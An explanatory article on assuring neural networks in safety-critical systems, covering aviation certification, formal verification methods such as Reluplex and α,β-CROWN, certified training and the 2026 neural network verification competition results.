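# Formal verification, causal reasoning and shared evaluation for dependable AI in safety-critical systems

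## What must be shown before a learned system is trusted with lives

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can harm people, property or the environment, such as flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators or radiation therapy machines. Many newer ones contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Camera software in a car learns to find pedestrians this way, and hospital imaging software can learn to find tumours. Methods for assuring ordinary software mostly do not apply to these components. Researchers are trying to fill the gap with formal verification (mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a stated property), causal reasoning about the effects of changing something, and shared tests that different groups can run on different systems.

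### How engineers assure ordinary software

No system is perfectly safe. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety in terms of risk, which combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Under this definition, a system is safe when its risk is below the level society will tolerate. That level is very low in commercial aviation. At the 2022 fatality risk, a person who took one jet flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

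Engineers start by listing a system's hazards, the ways it could cause harm. They estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is and choose a safeguard against it. They turn the safeguards into written requirements and build the system to meet them. Then they verify that the system meets the requirements and validate that it is the right system for its purpose. They keep monitoring it for as long as it is in service.

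Suppose the hazard is a thrust reverser opening in mid-air. This device redirects a jet engine's exhaust to slow the aircraft after landing. One requirement might be that the software never commands the reverser to open unless sensors show weight on the wheels. A programmer writes a few lines of code to check the sensors and labels the code with the requirement's number. A tester, working from the requirement and not the code, feeds in the possible sensor readings and confirms that the software never sends the command in flight.

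The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate ’78* that software falls into levels according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on an aircraft, from Level A, which has the most rigorous objectives, to Level E, which has none. Developers must trace requirements to code and code back to requirements so that every line has a purpose and no requirement goes unaddressed, as Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) explain in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*. At Level A, engineers also measure whether the tests derived from the requirements have adequately exercised the code, a check described in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015). If these tests do not reach some of the code, a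 test may be missing or the code may not belong there.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) still accepts exhaustive testing for simple equipment. For highly integrated systems, such testing is impractical because engineers either cannot determine every state the system might be in or could not run all the tests if they did. The FAA instead accepts a disciplined development process, and expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more damage. Much of the confidence in a finished aircraft therefore rests on that chain from hazard to requirement to line of code.

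The same guidance contains aviation's best-known safety number. The allowed probability of a failure falls as its effect gets worse:

| Severity of failure | Effect on people aboard, other than flight crew | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 10⁻⁷ or less |
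| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities | 10⁻⁹ or less |

A catastrophic failure must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may be enough to cause it. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so the limit for all systems combined was one per ten million hours. It later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

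These were rough assumptions, and the FAA does not treat the resulting figure as a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the figure is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA applies the figure only to hazards that it calls "statistically controllable". It relies on the development process to guard against mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, including software bugs.

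### What a neural network is

Most of the learned components in this field are neural networks. A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the distance and bearing of another aircraft, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

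The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The unit then applies a simple nonlinear function to z. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

For example, a unit might have two inputs with weights of 0.5 and −2, and a bias of 0.3. Inputs of 5 and 1 give z = 2.5 − 2 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the unit passes on 0.8. Inputs of 2 and 1 give z = −0.7, and the unit passes on 0 because z is negative. Without this nonlinear step, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, which could only represent straight-line relationships.

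An algorithm, rather than a person, sets a network's weights, and a large vision network has millions or billions of them. In the most common kind of training, developers collect examples with known answers and define a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on those examples. The algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even a loss of zero would guarantee nothing about the network's outputs on new examples.

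Developers can freeze a network's weights after training, which makes it a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Gariel and colleagues rule out networks that keep learning in service, because the aircraft would then depend on a model that nobody had verified.

### Where the chain breaks

A runway detector is hard to specify completely. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, argue that no text or engineering model can define every way a runway may look, given the weather, the light and the quirks of the sensor. Developers instead use a very large set of images and assume that the data will supply the requirements they could not write. The training images become the working definition of what the detector should do, and that definition is always incomplete because nobody can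 collect every possible image.

Tracing also fails for a neural network. A reviewer can trace a line in the thrust-reverser program to the requirement behind it, but no requirement mentions an individual weight, which contributes a little to a great many outputs. Tracing therefore cannot show that the developers have implemented every requirement or that the system has no unintended behaviour. Coverage analysis does not help much either, because the code that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions. A single image can exercise nearly all of that code and still reveal very little about how the network will handle the next image.

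Gariel and colleagues, who worked at the aviation company Xwing, compare a radar with a camera for spotting other aircraft. Engineers can analyse the radar from the bottom up, since they know the physics of the signal and the mathematics of each processing step. With the camera, they can only work from the top down, by training a network and measuring how well it performs. Gariel and colleagues propose setting error limits for particular situations, such as a tighter limit on missed aircraft at close range, and testing on a separate certification dataset, preferably collected by an independent party. This is workable, but it supports a weaker inference than tracing each processing step, because the results hold only if the dataset resembles the conditions of real flight.

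Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center report that researchers have fitted learned components into conventional aviation processes up to Level C, the middle of the five levels, in selected applications such as recognising runway signs. The standard methods are not sufficient above that level.

One obstacle is accuracy. The National Academies committee compared a leading vision network's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers commonly expect. The comparison is loose. The 97.0%, from a 2019 paper, is measured per image, while aviation counts failures per flight hour, and one misread video frame seldom brings down an aircraft. Still, the gap is enormous, and the committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close it. Designers have to make up the difference with other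 parts of the system, such as radar and lidar (laser ranging) that still work when the camera fails.

### Specification, operational design domain and distribution shift

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Some learned components have a complete one, but others, such as runway detectors, do not. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses a table that scores the possible advisories, such as a weak left turn or a strong right turn, in each encounter with another aircraft. The table is too big for current avionics. Christensen and colleagues report that even a heavily reduced version takes up over 2 gigabytes, while the latest variants of one widely known flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained small networks to reproduce the table, which serves as their specification, so any advisory that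 departs from it is an error.

The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. An automated car's domain might be freeways, in daylight, in good weather. Ideally, the car can detect when it is leaving that domain and will not continue. It might use satellite positioning to check the road and a camera to check for fog, but the National Academies committee points out that if the fog check is a learned component, it will also make mistakes. European aviation guidance also separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its learned part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers developers a tabular notation for this distinction.

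Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. It often occurs in hospitals, for example when a team trains an imaging model on scans from a university hospital and another hospital uses it for a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Training to minimise average error tends to reduce accuracy on rare cases in order to improve it on common ones. If cases that were rare at the first hospital are common at the second, the error rate rises even though the model is unchanged. The same problem occurs in road vehicles when the training images show stop signs in clear conditions and the model then has to recognise them in a storm.

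Statistical theory offers only limited protection here. Vidot and colleagues describe bounds of the form

Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where r is the error over all possible data, r̂ is the error on the training sample, and ε is a margin that depends on the complexity of the model, the number of examples and δ, the accepted chance that the bound fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two error rates differ by no more than ε. The usual theory assumes that the training sample and the later data come from the same unchanging distribution. A change of hospital violates exactly that assumption.

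Shifts are worse when the model has learned a shortcut, a correlation that helps on the training data but has no causal link to the answer. The National Academies committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on background snow to identify bears. Such a system can score well and still mistake a dog in snow for a bear.

### The research agenda of 2025

The National Academies committee concluded that putting learned components safely into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that draws on machine learning and systems engineering. It found that the two communities differ in methods, standards and culture. Machine-learning researchers mostly study how a component performs by itself, while safety engineers need to know how the whole system behaves when that component is wrong. The committee's evidence runs to the end of 2024, so its account of the state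 of the art is already somewhat dated.

The committee listed ten research gaps, the eighth of which concerns verification. Researchers had proved properties of neural networks, but mostly of networks trained on small image collections. The committee judged the methods to be orders of magnitude short of the scale needed for the perception models then in use. It also objected that the usual proofs cover small changes to pixels, which often cannot describe a change in the weather.

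Gap 4 is the need for practical ways to prevent models from learning non-causal relationships, or at least to detect when they have. The committee considered the theory of causality mature but worried about data, because the methods often need controlled interventions that may be hard to carry out where lives are at stake. Gap 5, the need for scalable ways to explain a model's predictions, is closely related because engineers use explanations to find such shortcuts.

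Gaps 2, 9 and 10 concern benchmarks and evaluation. Public datasets existed for very few safety-critical applications, and the committee wanted new ones that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. It also called for ways to evaluate whole systems throughout their service life, and for measures specific to a task and its operating conditions, because a general score such as overall accuracy is usually not enough to judge safety. The other four gaps cover data requirements, learning algorithms, and the representation and calibration of uncertainty.

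Formal verification, causal analysis and shared benchmarks establish different things about the same component. Formal verification checks whether a property holds for every input in a stated set. Testing cannot establish this for camera images, and a correct result on one image does not guarantee a correct result on a nearly identical one. Researchers have made AlexNet, a well-known network, label a school bus an ostrich by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Causal analysis examines what would happen if something were changed, such as whether the bear detector would still find the bear if an engineer removed the snow. A benchmark measures how well the system performs on a test that other people can repeat.

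## How a property of one neural network is proved

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a network f that has fixed weights, a set X of inputs, and a condition on the output. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that f(x) meets the condition for every x in X, or to find a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition. X usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier has to analyze whole regions of them at once.

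The property that researchers study most is local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. Suppose a network correctly labels an image x₀ as a stop sign. X is then the set of all images in which every pixel is within some small amount ε of its value in x₀. The network computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so the condition is:

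score(stop sign) − score(any other label) > 0, for all x in X

The verifier searches for the smallest value this margin can take in X. If that value is above zero, the property holds. Many other properties can be written in the same form, because engineers can add a final layer to the network that computes the quantity they want to bound.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown".

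### Why ReLU makes the problem hard

Each ReLU unit is either on (passing its input along) or off (outputting zero). If an engineer knew which units were on, the network would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs, whose largest and smallest values are easy to find. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Their proof shows that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

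1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This equals 0 when all three terms are 0, and 1 when at least one of them is 1. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. With n clauses, the sum can reach n only if some input satisfies every clause, so a verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches n has solved the 3-SAT problem. (The full proof adds a few more units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

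No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, so no verifier is likely to be fast on every network. But the result concerns the worst case. In a real network, many of the on/off patterns are impossible or irrelevant to the property, and verifiers get most of their speed from ruling out many such patterns at once.

### Interval bounds

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods differ:

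A = x₁ + x₂
B = x₁ − x₂
y = ReLU(A) + ReLU(B)

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 3, and would also like to prove the stricter limit of 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit, one layer at a time. A is the sum of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it lies between −2 and 2, and so does B. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 2. Adding the two upper bounds gives y ≤ 4, which proves neither property.

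The bound is correct but loose. A reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and B is then 0. The interval method ignores that A and B depend on the same inputs, so it allows a combination that cannot happen. In deeper networks this error builds up from layer to layer.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the bounds as formulas in the inputs instead of reducing them to numbers at each step. ReLU is not a straight line, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph is never below it:

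ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying this to both units gives:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with plain intervals. The relaxation proves y ≤ 3, but for y ≤ 2.5 the answer is still "unknown".

Lower bounds work similarly, except that the verifier can choose the line. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU graph. In the example, setting α = 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. Setting α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. CROWN, a widely used relaxation method, substitutes such lines backwards from the output to the inputs. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes step by step using gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the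 ascent stops early, though it may be loose.

### Branch and bound

To prove y ≤ 2.5, the verifier has to consider the on and off cases of a unit separately. It can begin with A.

If A is off, ReLU(A) is exactly 0 and only B needs a relaxation. Then y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which settles this branch. If A is on, ReLU(A) is exactly x₁ + x₂, and:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3

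That limit is no lower than before, so the verifier splits this branch again. With A and B both on, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. With A on and B off, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Every branch now has a limit of 2, so y cannot exceed 2. It reaches 2 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Is y ≤ 3? | Is y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | Proved | Unknown |
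| Relaxation, splitting on A only | 3 | Proved | Unknown |
| Relaxation, splitting on A and B | 2 | Proved | Proved |

This procedure is called branch and bound. It is complete for ReLU networks because no approximation remains once the verifier has split every undecided unit. It can also finish without checking every on/off pattern separately. The example has four patterns but took only three branches, because the verifier never had to split on B when A was off. In a large network, a good bound after only a few splits can rule out an enormous number of patterns.

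### How α,β-CROWN uses the splits

Each split also constrains the inputs. In the branch where A is off, x₁ + x₂ cannot be positive. The proof for the small example did not need this constraint, but proofs for deeper networks often need such constraints. General solvers for linear programming, the problem of optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints, can use them but are slow on large networks. CROWN is fast, but it computes its bounds over the original set of inputs in every branch, without the constraints added by the splits.

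Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the splits without a linear programming solver. Suppose a later layer requires an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂ in the branch where A is off. Over all the original inputs the maximum is 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, but that point is not in the branch. Since x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 in the branch, the quantity −β(x₁ + x₂) is never negative there for any β ≥ 0. Adding it gives a valid upper bound:

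2x₁ + x₂ ≤ (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂

With β = 0 the bound is still 3. With β = 1 the right-hand side is x₁, so the bound falls to 1, the true maximum in that branch.

The verifier gives each split its own β and carries these terms backwards through the network with the linear bounds. It adjusts the α's and β's together by gradient ascent, and the bound stays sound for any β of zero or more. Wang and colleagues proved that the best α's and β's give the same bound as a linear programming solver using the same limits on the hidden units. If a branch's splits contradict each other, the bound improves without limit, so the verifier can detect and discard that branch.

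The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many branches in parallel. Wang and colleagues tested the method on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 properties for each network and a limit of one hour per property. On one network, the method took 118 seconds on average and ran out of time on 3% of the properties. BaBSR, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier that used linear programming, took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36%. Some of the gain came from hardware, since BaBSR ran on ordinary processors.

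Branching also settles many cases that relaxation leaves open. On a small network for handwritten digits, relaxation alone proved local robustness for 15.8% of 1,000 images, and Wang and colleagues raised this to 72.7% with branching. The figure could not exceed 73.2%, because attacks had already found counterexamples for the remaining images.

The resulting verifier, α,β-CROWN, is still under development and won the field's annual competition in 2026. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), its developers list two main additions, cutting planes (extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds) and an exact solver for smaller networks.

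### Exact solvers

Exact solvers represent each ReLU precisely from the start. In mixed-integer programming, some variables must be whole numbers, and an engineer can give each unit a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If z is the unit's input, v its output and M a very large constant, four constraints describe the ReLU:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ z + M(1 − a), v ≤ Ma

When a = 1, these constraints force v to equal z, and when a = 0 they force v to be 0. The solver then searches over the a's, usually with its own branch-and-bound procedure.

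Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search through logical cases with a procedure for arithmetic. They look for an input that violates the property, and if they show that none exists, the property is proved. General-purpose SMT solvers performed poorly on neural networks because they tended to enumerate the on/off cases. Before 2017, even purpose-built tools could handle only very small networks, with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units.

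Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to postpone that enumeration. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that starts with values that may violate some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each unit one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after, and temporarily allows the pair to violate the ReLU relation. It repairs these pairs like any other violated constraint, and splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing the same pair five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest.

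### The ACAS Xu networks

The test case for Reluplex was an early prototype of the neural networks meant to replace the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, and all 45 together take up less than 3 megabytes. A network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left or right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left or right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

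Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues pointed out that this could not rule out errors between the tested points, and wrote ten properties for Reluplex to check. In one of them, the intruder is straight ahead and closing:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the intruder's bearing is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead
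- the intruder is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The other four advisories are all turns, so the network must command a turn. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours total.

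Other properties gave more mixed results. One required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property that covered nearly the whole input range of a single network. For another property, it found an input for which a network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had also found this error, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

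In one case the specification was at fault. Katz and colleagues had required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow, and 35 of the 36 networks violated this. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may continue to favour turning. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable. A verifier can only check the property it is given, so engineers still have to judge whether a counterexample shows a fault in the network or in the specification.

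Reluplex proved properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle, but its proofs have two important limits. First, it used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic was too slow. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that they could not guarantee strict soundness. Second, the properties concern a single output at a single moment. In the head-on case above, the aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and would cover the remaining distance in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees. The proof shows that the network commands a turn, but not whether the aircraft would miss each other. Determining that requires other methods, because it depends on how the aircraft move over time.

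### Certified training

Most networks are hard to verify because they were not trained with verification in mind. Certified training makes verification easier by including the verifier's bounds in the loss function. For each training image, the algorithm uses interval bounds to calculate the worst margin that any allowed change to the pixels might produce, then adjusts the weights to improve that margin. Over time, this produces weights that keep the intervals narrow.

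The older alternative, adversarial training, searches for a harmful change to each image and trains the network on the result. The search may miss the worst change, so it underestimates the worst-case loss, while interval bounds overestimate it. Most of the best current methods combine the two:

loss = (1 − λ) × (loss on the harmful image) + λ × (loss from the interval bounds)

The weight λ sets the balance. Training with intervals, the loosest bounds available, consistently gives better networks than training with tighter relaxations. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss function less smooth and therefore harder to minimise.

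In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first trained a "teacher" network adversarially. They then used interval bounds to train a second network of the same design, while also training it to match the teacher's outputs. They used α,β-CROWN to count the images for which the second network was provably robust. TinyImageNet in the table is a harder set of photographs with 200 classes.

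| Images | Largest change per pixel, as a share of the brightness range | Teacher's accuracy | Certified network's accuracy | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

The teachers were more accurate but almost impossible to verify. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images. On CIFAR-10, the provable networks were less accurate than their teachers by about 9 percentage points at the smaller change and 20 at the larger one. The gap from an ordinarily trained network is probably larger, because adversarial training itself tends to reduce accuracy.

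Loose bounds are no longer the main obstacle for these networks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, about 35% of the images have no robustness proof. The network mislabels about 21% of all the images even without a perturbation, attacks find a perturbation that changes the label for another 11%, and about 3% are undecided. A perfect verifier could therefore add proofs for only about 3% of the images, so further progress has to come from better networks.

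Progress of that kind has been slow, at least for larger changes. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared methods across the full range of trade-offs between accuracy and provable robustness, putting equal effort into tuning each one. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found only marginal gains since the first interval-based methods. At smaller changes, the gains were real and greater than researchers had thought.

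Published figures are also likely to be somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using the same test images on which they later report results. Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice to make their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 work with a separate set of images for tuning, every method did worse.

Even a certified accuracy of 65% is weaker evidence about a network in service than it may seem, because each proof covers only one test image and its close neighbours. A new image from a car's camera has no proof until somebody runs the verifier on it.

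### Fog, blur and new scanners

The National Academies committee raised a more basic objection about changes in the weather. Small, independent changes to pixels are a good model of an attacker tampering with an image, but fog reduces contrast across the entire scene, and a new hospital scanner may alter the brightness and sharpness of every scan. These changes are large when measured pixel by pixel, even though a person would still recognise the picture. A network might be provably robust to changes of 2/255 and still fail in fog.

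To cover fog, the verifier needs a set of inputs that contains foggy versions of the scene and leaves out most other images. Raising ε until the set includes fog would also include too many other images. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, every possible image is within 0.5 of a plain mid-grey one. At ε = 0.5, the network would therefore have to classify the grey image as both a stop sign and a pedestrian, which is impossible.

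The National Academies committee regarded generative models as a promising way to define such a set, and cited Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. In this approach, developers train a generative network G on pairs of images, such as the same scene with and without fog. G takes a clear image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a version of x with a particular kind and amount of fog. Developers then connect G to the classifier, so that the output of one is the input of the other, and ask the verifier to prove:

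classifier(G(x, z)) = correct label, for all z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ

Here ‖z‖ is the size of z, and δ limits how severe the change can be. The two networks together form a larger network with z as its input, so this is the same verification problem as before.

Generative networks often end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that is difficult to verify because it has no on and off cases to split. Wu and colleagues start with loose linear bounds on the sigmoid and look for a counterexample. If they find one that the actual sigmoid rules out, they tighten the bounds around that point and search again. They applied the method to changes such as blur and contrast in handwritten digits, and brightness and fog in CIFAR-10 images. Classifiers trained with these changes in mind had much higher provable robustness to them.

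The guarantee is only as good as the generative model G, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that a failed proof at least produces an image that developers can inspect to see whether the classifier or G is at fault. This is useful, but a successful proof produces no such image. If G has learned only light fog, the verifier may prove the property without revealing that heavier fog is missing. According to the supporting theory, if G is trained well enough, it can very probably produce an image close to the real foggy one, but the proof covers only the images G can produce, which may not include the real one.

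Scale is also a limitation. The benchmark for this approach in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) uses a generative model that slants handwritten digits, which are much simpler than images of a street in fog.

The approach is more convincing when engineers understand the physics of the change. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, worked with the defence company Elbit Systems on an airborne detector that looks for new wildfires in infrared images. One property was that making a fire brighter should not reduce the network's confidence below its original level. Brightness is a single number s, so the researchers added a layer in front of the detector that computes:

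image = background + s × fire pattern

The verifier then had to handle one input instead of every pixel, and it solved each query in under five minutes. The property is slightly weaker than it sounds, because it allows confidence to rise and then dip, as long as it never falls below its starting level.

The other property concerned blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its energy over a patch of five by five pixels. The spread varies between sensors, even of the same model, because of small manufacturing differences. Refaeli and colleagues wanted to prove that the detector would still report the fire for every position within the pixel, every plausible amount of blur and every brightness in the operating range. These queries had only four inputs but were much harder to solve than the brightness queries.

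The manufacturer had supplied a formula for the blur and checked it against laboratory measurements, so the formula was much better supported by evidence than a generative model trained on photographs usually is. But existing verifiers could not handle the formula directly, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it. Any error in the imitation carries over to the set of images that the proof covers. A hospital could do something similar for a new scanner if it had measured how the new scanner's images differ from the old ones. A change in the mix of patients would be much harder to model, because no formula turns one patient's scan into another's.

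## How verification tools are compared and how far they reach

Developers compare their verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 in 2026.

Each test consists of a network, a property and a time limit. All tools read networks in ONNX, a common file format, and properties in VNN-LIB, a language for specifying what a network must not do. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with many ordinary processor cores or one with a graphics processor. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools used graphics processors.

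A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect answer, and gets nothing for running out of time. The organisers rescale the points within each benchmark (a set of related tests) so that the best tool gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Tests solved, of 3,373 | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
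|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
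| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation, without branching. It still solved 46% of the tests, so nearly half of them are now fairly easy.

### A verifier written by AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the software while a person directed it in plain language. Vibecheck combines several established methods with a branch-and-bound solver, which runs on graphics processors and which its developers think may be new. Bak's group also entered an older tool, nnenum, which finished eleventh.

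The VNN-COMP website lists Bak as one of the competition's two general chairs, and Bak also helped propose three of the 24 benchmarks. This overlap is normal in the competition. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven benchmarks. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the organisers publish the scoring scripts and every result, so outsiders can check the ranking.

Vibecheck, a program whose code came mostly from an AI model, had no incorrect answers in the competition. This is good evidence that the program is correct, but the competition can miss errors.

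### How far to trust the word "proved"

The organisers rejected at least one answer from eight of the 13 tools. The totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer, for example, reported a last-minute bug that had corrupted the tool's counterexamples. Counterexample errors are much less dangerous because anyone can detect them by running the network, while an engineer who trusts a false proof will stop looking for the fault.

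The penalty for a wrong answer is also milder than it looks. Suppose a tool is unsure about a property and has a probability p of being wrong if it answers "proved". On average, guessing gains points if:

10(1 − p) − 150p > 0

Guessing raises a tool's expected score whenever p, the probability that the guess is wrong, is below 1/16, so a tool that is 94% sure does better by guessing. That standard is far too low for an aircraft. A benchmark score also cannot fall below zero, which limits the effect of repeated errors. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties in one benchmark and eight in another, scored zero in both, and still finished fourth.

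Some false proofs may go unpenalised. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim of a violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, every "proved" answer counts as correct. SobolBox benefits from this rule. It samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports a property as proved if the extremes it finds satisfy that property. Its developer openly describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox received credit for 204 of them and only two penalties overall.

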